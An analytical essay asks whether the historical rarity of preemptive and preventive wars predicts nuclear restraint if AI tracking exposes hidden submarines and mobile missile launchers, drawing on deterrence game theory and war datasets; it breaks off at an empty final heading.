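# Whether the rarity of preemptive attack predicts nuclear restraint if AI exposes hidden forces

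## The argument from history and the reply to it

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only while the adversary believes that its victim could still fire back after an attack. Much of that confidence today comes from submarines and missile-carrying trucks, which survive because no enemy can find them all. Artificial intelligence may make them easier to find by sifting satellite images, radar returns and underwater sound far faster than human analysts can. If it does, a state with a large lead in AI might one day be able to destroy a rival's whole arsenal before the rival could respond.

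People often look to history to predict whether a government would strike first if AI exposed a rival's hidden nuclear forces. Leaders have almost never struck first because they feared an imminent attack, and no state has launched a nuclear first strike on a nuclear-armed rival, even when the rival's forces looked vulnerable. Some people expect this restraint to last. Others think the record is barely relevant, because no past leader faced the choice that AI might create.

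### How a second-strike force deters

A *first strike* is a nuclear attack made before the other side has used nuclear weapons. Here the term refers to an attack on the other side's nuclear forces. A *second-strike force* consists of the weapons a state expects to survive such an attack and be usable in retaliation.

Suppose that Country B has 100 nuclear warheads: 60 in underground silos, 20 on trucks and 20 on a submarine at sea. Country A has many more and knows exactly where B's silos are. With good planning and some luck, A might destroy all the warheads in the silos and on the trucks. But if the submarine survives, B can still fire 20 warheads, and A may lose 20 cities. Even destroying 80% of B's warheads would leave A facing disaster, so A does not attack. B knows that A has reasoned this way, so it can wait out a crisis without launching first. Strategists use the term *crisis stability*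 for a situation in which neither side would gain enough from striking first for a crisis to push it to attack.

Deterrence therefore depends much more on how many weapons would survive an attack than on the size of the whole arsenal. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, estimates that China had about 620 warheads in July 2026 for use on land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. By the logic of the example, China can accept that gap as long as enough of its 620 warheads would reach their targets.

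The main launch platforms survive in different ways. Silos rely on hardening rather than concealment. An attacker needs almost a direct hit to be sure of destroying one, and China has built about 320 in its northern deserts, so destroying them all would take hundreds of accurate strikes. Silo missiles can also be launched quickly, which allows *launch on warning*, meaning retaliation when sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. China appears to be moving toward this posture. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, the US Defense Department judged in December 2025 that Chinese radars and infrared satellites could enable a counterstrike before the first incoming warhead explodes.

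A *ballistic missile submarine* (SSBN), a nuclear-powered boat that carries long-range nuclear missiles, is fragile once found, so it depends on staying hidden. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers mostly have to listen, and modern boats are very quiet. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, said they are quiet enough to collide with each other by accident, in a podcast interview published in March 2026 by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who misses a single boat could still face devastating retaliation.

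A *mobile launcher* is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile. It is easy to destroy once located, but it can hide under netting or bridges or in tunnels, and its crew can make short moves at night or under cloud. Russia and China rely on such launchers. The United States has none on its roads, partly because the public would not have accepted them, and Britain puts all its warheads on submarines.

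A nuclear force is *exposed* when an enemy can locate its hidden parts well enough to attack them. AI matters here mainly for submarines and mobile launchers, since the locations of silos are already known. An attacker could also try to cut the victim's communications or shoot down the missiles that survive, but nuclear states have prepared for the loss of their headquarters. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the leadership was gone.

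### Why a state strikes first, and what it hopes to destroy

*Preemption* means striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. In a *preventive attack*, the attacker faces no imminent attack but expects the balance of power to worsen and prefers to fight now. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, says that the preemptor wants to strike first rather than second, while the preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. Its standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, and its examples of preventive attack are Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak nuclear facility in Iraq and the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones.

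Preemptive and preventive attacks are harder to tell apart in real cases. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, argues that academics who insist on the distinction have trouble drawing it themselves, and that much of it comes down to moral preference. The distinction is still worth keeping because it affects which past cases count as evidence. A government that had found every enemy submarine this year, and expected to lose track of them again next year, would have a strong motive for preventive attack but perhaps no fear that the enemy was about to strike.

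Attacks also differ in how much they have to achieve. *Counterforce* means targeting an enemy's weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. A *disarming strike* is a counterforce first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate with nuclear weapons; older texts call it a "splendid" first strike. *Damage limitation* means destroying part of the arsenal so that retaliation does less harm, without expecting to prevent it. In the example above, A's attack fails as a disarming strike but limits damage substantially, because A faces retaliation from 20 warheads instead of 100.

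Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic theorists think even 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal getting through would be so devastating that it would mean little to talk of winning. American policy has long taken the other view, that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Where "unacceptable" damage begins is a political judgement, and Winter-Levy doubts that anyone can set the threshold in advance.

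### The case for expecting restraint

The argument from history is strongest for the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why it did not use them against the Soviet Union. In Winter-Levy's account, American leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack, did not want another war and did not want the world to see them as the aggressor. If their reasons for restraint were political and moral, better sensors will not remove those reasons.

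The restraint also outlasted the monopoly and held through decades of hostility, including the period from the 1960s to the 1980s when the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. Restraint is not limited to nuclear weapons. RAND found that striking first usually does the attacker serious political damage abroad, which can outweigh even a large military advantage. Israel decided for this reason not to preempt against Egypt in October 1973, and Egypt then attacked.

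The moral objection to attacking first is far stronger with nuclear weapons. Scholars call the revulsion against using them the *nuclear taboo*, and leaders in Washington and Moscow seem to have felt it. During the Cold War, even a flawless counterforce strike would have killed tens of millions of people through fallout alone.

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, add reasons a leader might decide against attacking. The leader would have to launch hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on a belief that the attack would work. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so a technical breakthrough would not immediately become a usable war plan. The gain is uncertain too, since the United States had every technological advantage over the Taliban and still lost. Leaders also know what nuclear war looks like, whereas the harm in letting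 a rival win the AI race is vague.

Apart from the question of willingness, Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) also doubt that any leader could be certain of success. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*, a reprint of their *Foreign Affairs* article, they argue that finding submarines will remain a matter of probability, and that states are unlikely to attack unless they are sure of succeeding. Lalwani added in the interview that to be certain of having found every weapon, a state would also have to be certain of having seen through every decoy and trick, and that nobody can rehearse an actual attack.

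Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, shares this doubt. He expects AI to help hiders deceive as much as it helps seekers see, and calls it a "fog of war machine". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his view with more alarmed ones. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent.

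The first claim is that leaders will not be certain, and the second is that leaders who were certain would still hold back. History bears on the second claim. The case for restraint depends on history only if the doubts about the technology turn out to be wrong, and Lalwani grants that very fast AI progress "could really change the calculus".

### The reply

The argument from history is that preemptive attacks have been rare, so states would probably show restraint even if AI exposed hidden nuclear forces. The reply is that states showed this restraint while those forces were hidden and an attacker could not expect to destroy them, so the record is weak evidence of what states would do if they could.

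On this view, the threat of retaliation has prevented nuclear attack since the late 1950s. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have had to prevent launch on warning, destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and silo, intercept any missiles that were still launched, and overcome the nuclear taboo, all at once. No nuclear power could do all this to a major rival, so the danger of trying is enough to explain why leaders held back, without appealing to ethics or reputation. The political scientists Lieber and Press likewise accept that there was a nuclear stalemate in the later decades of the Cold War, but they attribute it to the technology of the time, which they say has since changed.

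The years of American monopoly look like an exception, but sceptics say that even as the only country with the bomb, the United States lacked the means to win a war with it. If they are right, some leaders held back because they expected retaliation and others because they could not win, and none refused a strike that was nearly sure to succeed.

Pimpale then argues that the obstacles to a disarming strike may not last, because they were never physically insurmountable, only too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper for the leading state. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender spends only a tenth as much, and a state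 that has struck first can afford to intercept the missiles that survived.

The moral limits may loosen as well. According to Lieber and Press, very accurate nuclear weapons allow attacks that create almost no fallout. Pimpale puts the possible death toll of such a strike in the tens of thousands, which he considers within the range of death tolls in wars that states have been willing to start. The Cold War taboo was against killing tens of millions. No past leader had to decide whether it also applied to a strike that would kill far fewer people.

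AI could also make a first strike more tempting. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether AI will break deterrence. If it does, they argue, the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) could become in effect the only nuclear power and dictate terms to the rest. A government might also strike because it feared that its rival was about to reach that position.

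### Two governments, two decisions

Nuclear restraint depends on two governments, the one that could disarm its rival and the one that fears being disarmed. Both arguments are framed as if only one government had to show restraint. The two face different choices, and evidence about one may not apply to the other.

The stronger state's motive for attacking would usually be preventive, because its opportunity may close once the rival adapts. The American monopoly is therefore the natural comparison. If the exposed state comes to believe that an attack is imminent, it faces *use-it-or-lose-it pressure*, the incentive to fire vulnerable weapons before the enemy destroys them. That motive is preemptive, so the rarity of preemptive war bears on it more directly. In a crisis, each state's fear can increase the other's. The stronger state may worry that the exposed one is about to fire, which would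 give it a preemptive motive too.

China already has some of the worries of an exposed state. Stanciuc's article summarises a *New York Times* review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, which found that military researchers feared American AI would make China's missiles easier to find and destroy. Two of the researchers, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that AI could cut the time for American nuclear decisions from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

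A government that fears AI will expose its hidden forces has options short of a preemptive attack. It can build more warheads, keep its launchers moving faster, give lower commanders launch authority or rely more on launch on warning. Goldstein and Salib think some states might install "dead hand" systems, which launch automatically. A government could also sabotage its rival's AI projects or seek a treaty, though Pimpale sees little reason for the leading state to sign one. Several of these steps make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Horowitz (2026) argues more generally that the less confidence states have in their second-strike forces, the more likely they are to adopt AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed.

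None of this requires the force to actually be exposed. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A state could also lose that confidence by wrongly believing that a rival has such AI. Such mistakes are likely because much of the improvement would come from better analysis of data an intelligence agency already had, which other states cannot observe as easily as new satellites and sensors.

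### What each side would have to show

Someone who expects restraint would have to show that past leaders held back for reasons that would still apply if the other side could not retaliate. The best evidence would be leaders who thought a first strike would work and refused it anyway. Failing that, records of leaders' deliberations might show that scruples or concern for reputation held them back, rather than the losses they expected. The restraint would also have to hold across many governments for many years, since a single exception would mean a nuclear attack, and it would have to extend to strikes meant only to limit damage. The argument would have to cover the exposed state as well as the stronger one, because the exposed state might panic and strike even if the stronger one never does.

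Defenders of the reply would have to show that past leaders expected retaliation or doubted they could win, which is a claim about what advisers told those leaders and what the leaders believed. They would also have to show that AI could make a disarming strike almost certain to succeed, and that a leader would trust the system reporting this. Even then, they would have shown only that the historical record is a poor guide. To predict an attack, they would need evidence that people who are offered near-certain success take it.

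## How confident a leader would have to be

A leader considering a first strike has to weigh the risk that it will fail and bring retaliation against the risk that the enemy will strike first if the leader waits. The odds of success that a leader would insist on therefore depend partly on how likely an enemy attack seems. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers a way to compare these risks.

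### Striking out of fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether two sides that both prefer peace could frighten each other into war. The paper became a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). In his example, a householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot because he expects the burglar to think that.

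Schelling tested the idea with a simple game. Each state gets 1 from peace, 0 if both attack at once, and h if it catches the other by surprise, in which case the victim gets −h. Each state also has a known probability P of attacking without good reason, through irrationality or accident. If h is 0.5 and P is 0.2 for both states, attacking a rival that has decided on peace is worth 0.4 on average, because the rival holds back 80% of the time and the attacker then gets 0.5. If both decide on peace, each can expect 0.64, because there is a 64% chance that neither attacks by mistake, and the gains and losses from a mistaken attack cancel out. Both therefore choose peace. If P rises to 0.8, attacking is worth 0.1 and choosing peace only 0.04, so both attack.

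Schelling found no spiral of fear in this game. Peace holds as long as P stays below 1 − h. When both states know that P is below this limit, neither has a reason to attack in self-defence, so neither has to worry that the other will. Above the limit, both attack at once.

The limit, 1 − h, is the amount by which a successful surprise attack is worse than peace. If success would be almost as good as peace, a slight suspicion is enough to start a war. Schelling also considered attacks that achieve surprise only with probability Q. The limit then rises to 1 − Qh, so peace is more stable when surprise is less certain. He concluded that a state can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to attack by surprise, or even by paying for its enemy's alarm system.

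The spiral does appear when fear makes an attack more probable without anyone deciding on one. A warning system can miss a bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and adjusting it to make one error less often makes the other more likely. A frightened state will accept more false alarms. Its rival then faces a higher risk of a mistaken attack and adjusts its own system in the same way. Depending on the numbers, these adjustments level off or keep escalating. An exposed state that relied on launch on warning would be vulnerable to this spiral.

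Doubt about the other side's motives can also bring the spiral back. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) assume that each government knows its own reluctance to attack but not its rival's. Suppose that attacking a passive rival gains 1, that staying passive against an aggressive one loses 10, and that reluctance lowers a government's payoff from attacking by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. Governments with a reluctance below 1, one in nine, attack whatever they expect their rival to do. The risk of facing one of them makes attacking worthwhile for governments with a reluctance below 2 as well. That raises the risk further, so attacking becomes worthwhile for those below 3, and so on up to 9. Every government attacks, though eight in nine would have stayed peaceful if they had been sure their rival would too. If reluctance ranges from 0 to 18 instead, the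 chain stops at 2, because many governments would hold back even if they were certain that their rival would attack.

The aggressive act in this model could be as mild as buying weapons, so the model does not predict nuclear strikes. It does show how a strong dislike of attacking can stop fear from spreading. Baliga and Sjöström also found that talking can almost remove the danger if true aggressors are rare. Secrecy increases the danger. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) distinguish public misperceptions, which eventually give way to cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict. A state that hid a breakthrough in tracking, or a rival that wrongly imagined one, could create the private kind.

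According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, there is little historical evidence that military pressures of this sort have been the main cause of modern wars. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which inspired much of the Cold War fear of surprise attack, followed months of American demands that both governments understood would probably lead to war. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, found almost no formal models behind American nuclear strategy, despite a common belief that game theory had shaped it. Such models can show what follows from an assumption, but leaders may reason differently.

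### Why not settle, or back down?

Both sides lose something in a war, so they should usually be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a large first-strike advantage can prevent this, because neither side can trust the other to keep the deal. He compares the two sides to gunslingers with no sheriff to restrain them. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Promising to cooperate for as long as the other does would not help, because a gunslinger who was betrayed would be dead and unable to retaliate.

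In Fearon's notation, pf is State A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and ps is its chance if State B does. CA and CB are the costs of war to each state, measured against the value of the prize in dispute. No division of the prize can keep the peace if

pf − ps > CA + CB

Suppose that each state would lose the equivalent of 15% of the prize by fighting, and that A wins 60% of the time if it attacks first and 40% if B does. A will not attack if it gets at least 45% of the prize, and B will not attack if A gets at most 55%, so any split in between is safe. If the odds change to 90% and 10%, A needs at least 75% and B will let it have at most 25%, so no split satisfies both.

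As long as retaliation is assured, the damage from nuclear war would outweigh almost any prize, so the inequality does not hold. It would also not hold if only one state could disarm the other, because war would still ruin the exposed state. The stronger state could demand nearly everything, and the exposed state would have good reason to give it. The gunslingers' problem arises in full only if each state could disarm the other.

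Fearon doubted that such extreme cases explain many wars. Even in July 1914, European leaders did not think that one side would want to attack no matter what deal they reached, and they had been living at peace with the same weapons. He thought it more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept and so aggravate other causes of war. If AI exposed a force within a few years, a history of peace with the same weapons might be less reassuring. Powell (2006) treats first-strike advantage as one of several situations in which a large, rapid shift in power can make bargaining fail.

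A frightened leader can also back down. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied crises in which striking first is better than striking second, but even the state that strikes first suffers terrible retaliation. He identified four general conditions under which nobody strikes. A leader would launch only if war looked so likely that striking first seemed the least bad option, and conceding the disputed issue will usually be less bad than that. If each leader knows that the other can concede, neither has much reason to expect war.

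Powell's book chapter *Stability and the lack of control* (online edition 2009) extended the analysis to more than two nuclear powers. With M powers, a crisis is completely stable if a first strike becomes worthwhile only when a leader believes the probability of war is above (M − 1)/M. For three powers, such as the United States, Russia and China, that threshold is two-thirds.

Powell's 1989 argument depends on retaliation being terrible even after a successful strike. A leader who expected no retaliation might prefer striking to backing down. A state whose forces were exposed could still back down, but that would help only if it ended the danger. A concession over Taiwan, for example, would not satisfy a rival that wanted to destroy those forces while it had the chance.

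Leaders may also avoid the crisis altogether. Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, point out that if one state could destroy most of its rival's arsenal, the weaker state would expect an attack in any war and so have a reason to fire first. Both states know this, so both avoid conventional war. Among pairs of nuclear states between 1950 and 1992, they found that a move from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one was associated with a 950% increase in the probability of a militarised dispute. This is only weak evidence about the effect of exposing hidden forces. There were just 46 disputes, some of them only threats, and the basic measure counts a balance as unstable when one side has no reliable way to hit the other's homeland.

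### A rule for striking first

A simple calculation brings these considerations together. Let L be the loss a leader's country would suffer in a nuclear attack. Let C be the downside of even a perfectly successful strike, including fallout, condemnation abroad and the leader's horror at the killing. Let p be the chance that the strike destroys every weapon the enemy could use to retaliate, and r the chance that the enemy will attack if the leader waits.

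A leader who strikes pays C in any case and also suffers L if the strike fails, which has a probability of 1 − p. A leader who waits suffers L with probability r. On average, striking is less costly than waiting if

(1 − p)L + C < rL

If L is 100, C is 5 and p is 0.5, the expected loss from a strike is 50 + 5 = 55. The leader then strikes only if r exceeds 0.55, so an enemy attack would have to look more likely than not. If p is 0.99, the expected loss falls to 1 + 5 = 6, and the leader strikes if r exceeds 0.06. But if C is 40, the leader strikes only if r exceeds 0.41, even with p at 0.99.

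Two hypothetical leaders each face a crisis in which r is 0.3. One has a C of 5 and the other a C of 40. With a 50% chance of success, neither strikes, and a historian would see the same restraint in both. If AI raises the chance of success to 99%, the leader with a C of 5 strikes and the other does not.

The dispute over the historical record is about whether past leaders were more like the first of these two leaders or the second. If they held back because they feared retaliation, (1 − p)L, better tracking could remove most of their reason for restraint. If they held back because of C, most of that reason would remain. Restraint when p was low is consistent with both explanations, so it can't settle the question. American planners' estimates of p in the early Cold War and experiments that vary the odds of success are more useful evidence.

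Some theorists leave out C. Kroenig and Trager, for example, omit the psychological and ethical costs of a first strike because these vary so much between leaders. In their model, the cost of nuclear war to the attacker therefore shrinks to almost nothing as success becomes certain. Anyone who reasons this way will expect AI to make a first strike very tempting, but only because they have left out what believers in restraint consider most important.

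### What the rule leaves out

The only motive for attack in this rule is fear. When r is close to zero, a leader who follows it will not strike, however good the odds, unless C is close to zero too. But a leader might also hope to gain from victory, for example by removing a rival for good. If G is the value of that gain, striking pays when

(1 − p)L + C < rL + pG

If p is 0.99, C is 5 and G is 10, the left side is 6 and the gain alone is worth 9.9, so the leader would attack even without fearing an attack. That would be a preventive attack or plain aggression, and either could happen without a crisis. If C is 40, the same gain is far too small to justify an attack by itself.

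The rule also leaves out the option of backing down. Suppose a concession would reliably end the crisis at a loss of 20. A strike with an average loss of 55 would then be worse than conceding, however large r was, which resembles Powell's result. But a strike with an average loss of 6 could still look better than conceding.

The values of p and r are also not independent. The discovery that raises p can also raise r by creating use-it-or-lose-it pressure. The exposed state may also spend heavily to lower p again. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterring attack then takes so many arms.

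Some of the horrors of nuclear war restrain a leader less than they seem to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the race to build artificial general intelligence and finds that a catastrophe that would hurt both rivals equally, whoever caused it, does not affect either one's decision. The same could be partly true of nuclear war. Suppose that 30 of the 40 points in C stand for worldwide damage that an enemy attack would also cause. Waiting then risks a loss of 130 instead of 100, and at a p of 0.99 the leader strikes if r exceeds about 0.32 rather than 0.41. The deaths and guilt that only the leader's own strike would bring still count in full.

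### Why a high chance of total success is hard to reach

For a whole attack to have a 99% chance of success, each part has to be far more reliable than that. Suppose an attacker must destroy 100 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At those odds, with C at 5, the leader would need to think an enemy attack at least 68% likely before striking. To raise the chance of total success to 99%, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each target.

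An attacker might try to reach the necessary confidence by aiming two weapons at every target. If each weapon fails 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both fail only once in 10,000 attempts. A second weapon helps when the first malfunctions or misses, but not when a missile truck has driven away or was a decoy, because both warheads then hit the wrong place.

In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent. If every attack relied on the same tracking system, and that system either worked perfectly or was completely wrong, a 99% chance that it worked would give a 99% chance of destroying everything, which is much better than 37%. But in the remaining 1% of cases, the whole arsenal might survive. A leader would then have to worry less about missing a single truck through bad luck and much more about whether the tracking system was reliable.

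### Doubt about the estimate

Suppose that advisers report a 99% chance of success, but there is a 10% chance that the enemy has deceived them, and a strike based on deception would succeed only 20% of the time. The real chance of success is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.911

or about 91%. With C at 5, the leader now strikes only if r exceeds 0.14, more than twice the earlier threshold of 0.06.

Better sensors would hardly help if they could be fooled just as easily. Even if the advisers reported 100%, the true figure would be only 92%. Cutting the chance of deception from 10% to 1% would raise the true figure to about 98%. Past a certain point, a leader gains much more from checking the estimate for deception than from improving the sensors.

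An attacker would have difficulty checking how reliable its method is because, as Lalwani objects, nobody can rehearse an actual attack. To be 95% confident that a method works at least 99.99% of the time, an attacker would need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure. A state cannot run anywhere near that many realistic trials against another country's hidden missiles.

A state can test most parts of a disarming strike, but it cannot practise destroying all the targets within the same few minutes. A navy can follow foreign submarines in peacetime and note how often it loses them, and an army can hide its own launchers and see whether its analysts find them. These tests would provide real evidence, and a long run of successes might impress a president. But they would not show how an enemy would hide its launchers or what tricks it is saving for a war.

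Another reply is that the victim has never rehearsed its retaliation either, so a leader may hope that some of the surviving missiles will fail or that nobody will manage to give the order. This is a fair point, but the attacker would be relying on another uncertain estimate, which will do little to reassure a leader who dislikes risking whole cities.

If Geist is right that AI will help deception as much as detection, the 10% in the example may be too low. A state could use AI to design decoys, produce false radio traffic or work out which disguises confuse its rival's software. It could also behave misleadingly in peacetime so that the rival's software learns the wrong patterns.

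Deception has limits. A decoy that fools a camera may not fool radar, and disguising a truck does little good if the enemy has watched it continuously since it left its garage. The hider also has to guess which sensors it needs to fool. Geist's argument is more convincing for rivals with similar AI than for the case that worries Pimpale, where one state is far ahead and might see through anything its rival could devise. Even then, the leading state would have trouble confirming that it had seen through every deception.

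This kind of doubt restrains the stronger state more than it reassures the exposed one. A government that uses decoys usually cannot tell whether they are working, so it may put its forces on hair-trigger alert anyway.

### Whether a partial success could be tempting

In the calculation so far, a strike that misses one weapon is no better than one that misses them all. But supporters of damage limitation think even an imperfect first strike can be worth making if war is coming anyway.

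This disagreement greatly changes the threshold for striking, even when the forces and the odds are the same. Suppose again that there are 100 targets, each with a 99% chance of destruction, and that each carries one warhead. On average, one survives. Let L = 100 stand for the loss of 20 cities, so that each city counts for 5. A leader who thinks losing one city is as bad as losing 20 faces an expected loss of 63 from retaliation, plus a C of 5, and strikes only if r exceeds 0.68. A leader who counts the cities one by one faces an expected loss of about 5, plus the same C, and strikes if r exceeds 0.10.

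A leader is most tempted to strike after giving up hope of peace. If r is 1, the original rule requires only that p exceed C/L, which is 5% in the low-cost case and 40% in the high-cost case. Even a poor strike can then seem better than waiting. The Pentagon official Paul Nitze saw this danger in Schelling's 1961 proposal to use a few nuclear weapons as a signal in the Berlin crisis. He objected that after several rounds of signalling, somebody would decide to seize the advantage of an all-out attack.

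American policy gives the damage-limitation view some support. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces the American interest in counterforce and preemption largely to the defence of allies. The Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces in Europe, and an American promise to start a nuclear war for West Germany was hard to believe if it meant accepting the full force of Soviet retaliation. The United States kept buying accurate counterforce missiles after the 1972 arms control treaties. This shows that governments will pay for the ability to limit damage, but not that having it would lead them to start a nuclear war, since the same weapons can also strengthen a threat or be used in a war that another state started.

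There is also evidence that a partial advantage changes less than its supporters hope. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, found that missile defences would have only modest effects on crises unless they were very good. The average of one surviving warhead can also be misleading, because the surviving target may be a fully loaded submarine rather than a truck with one warhead.

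## How rare preemption has been, and what the count can support

The claim that leaders almost never preempt comes mainly from *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), by the political scientist Dan Reiter. The title refers to the idea, often held by Cold War strategists, that fear alone could turn a crisis into a war. Their standard example was July 1914. Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted a war as preemptive only if the attacker started it mainly because it feared being attacked soon. He found three, about 4.5% of the total: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967.

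Even a count of three may be too high. According to RAND, some scholars think the great powers went to war in 1914 less from fear of being struck first than to keep their promises to allies. The political scientist Richard Betts writes in *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities* (2003) that American forces would almost certainly not have attacked China in 1950, which would mean that China's leaders preempted an attack that was not coming.

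In *Causes of War*, Van Evera lists seven major wars since 1740 that plausibly grew out of a real or imagined advantage in moving first. These include Reiter's three, Germany's attack on Norway in 1940, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 and 1973. But his category is wider than preemption. It also covers, for example, cases where a state hides its strength for fear of being struck first, and its rival then starts a war it would have avoided had it known that strength. Van Evera agrees that a first-move advantage rarely produces the mutual fear of surprise attack that Schelling described.

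Reiter gave several reasons why preemption is rare. Leaders know that fear can start a war, so they turn to diplomacy when they see the danger. States planning an attack try to hide it, and their victims seldom find out in time to strike first. Betts adds that a government that sees its rival mobilising can rarely tell whether the rival means to attack or is only taking precautions.

Better sensors might weaken the second explanation. A state that could follow its rival's missile trucks would also be more likely to see them preparing to fire, and so to have enough warning to preempt.

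### A count that comes out far higher

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, found that between 19% and 33% of 79 major wars from 1816 to 1997 were preemptive or preventive. He inferred motives from the Correlates of War databases instead of examining the reasons for each war. The databases record who attacked first and which states were "revisionist", meaning that they wanted to overturn the status quo. Lindley reasoned that a state content with the status quo has little reason to attack a revisionist one unless it is afraid. Fifteen wars fitted that pattern, which gives the 19% figure. In another 11, both sides were revisionist or neither was, so the motive was unclear. Including those wars gives the 33% figure.

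To sort the 11 unclear wars, Lindley looked at the attackers' strength. In the 15 clear cases, the attacker had on average 45% of the two sides' combined power, compared with 70% for revisionists that attacked satisfied states. Adding the 11 to the 15 raised the average only to 48%, about what one would expect if eight of the 11 were fearful attacks and three were ordinary aggression. Lindley's best estimate was therefore 23 wars, or 29%.

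Most of the gap between 4.5% and 29% arises because Lindley counted preemptive and preventive wars together. He had to, because the databases do not record how imminent a threat was. The rest comes from his coding rule, which produces some strange results. Only one of Reiter's three cases, the Six-Day War, is among the 15, and it drops out under a second database's definition of who started a war, because that database records Syria as taking the first military action. The rule excludes the First World War, because Austria-Hungary was both the attacker and the revisionist, but includes the American war in Vietnam and Italy's 1911 attack on the Ottoman Empire, which was a war to seize Libya.

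Lindley knew about such anomalies and kept them in to avoid being accused of picking cases that suited him. He expected the errors to cancel out, but they may not. His figures roughly indicate how often satisfied states attack, but they are a poor guide to how often leaders attack because they expect to be attacked.

The attackers' weakness is more interesting because, if Lindley's interpretation is right, it shows that states sometimes attack out of fear even when the odds are against them. The attackers won only 47% of these wars. Their weakness makes them more like a state whose nuclear forces are exposed than one that could disarm its rival, but none of them had to expect its cities to be destroyed within the hour.

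### Which record a disarming strike belongs to

Preventive motives are far more common than preemptive ones, as the political scientist Jack Levy argued in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). Drawing on his work and that of others, RAND lists eight wars between major powers since 1792 in which one side attacked to stop its position from getting worse. They include Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Germany's on the Soviet Union in 1941. The First World War is on this list too, because German leaders feared Russia's growing strength as well as its mobilisation.

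Counts of preemptive attacks can be too high or too low. Betts notes that nearly every government that attacks calls its attack defensive, so a count that took leaders at their word would be too high. The report for the Office of Net Assessment argues that counts may also be too low, because people are reluctant to accept that dictators feared their neighbours or that democracies planned to start wars, and so forget many of the cases.

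The same report describes a test some analysts use to distinguish the two kinds of war. In a preemptive situation both sides would be better off attacking first, while in a preventive one only one side wants war at that moment. By this test too, a strike by the only state able to disarm its rival is preventive, so RAND's eight wars are more relevant to it than Reiter's three. Reiter's count is relevant to strikes by the exposed state and to cases where two states can each disarm the other.

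This weakens the argument from history but does not reverse it. RAND also reports that states often pass up good opportunities for preventive war. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found that Germany had better chances to fight Russia well before 1914, but that domestic politics and concern for its reputation held it back. One theory is that democracies rarely launch preventive wars, though RAND considers it doubtful after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nobody has a full list of the opportunities that states passed up, so nobody can calculate a rate from the eight wars.

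### Rare compared with what?

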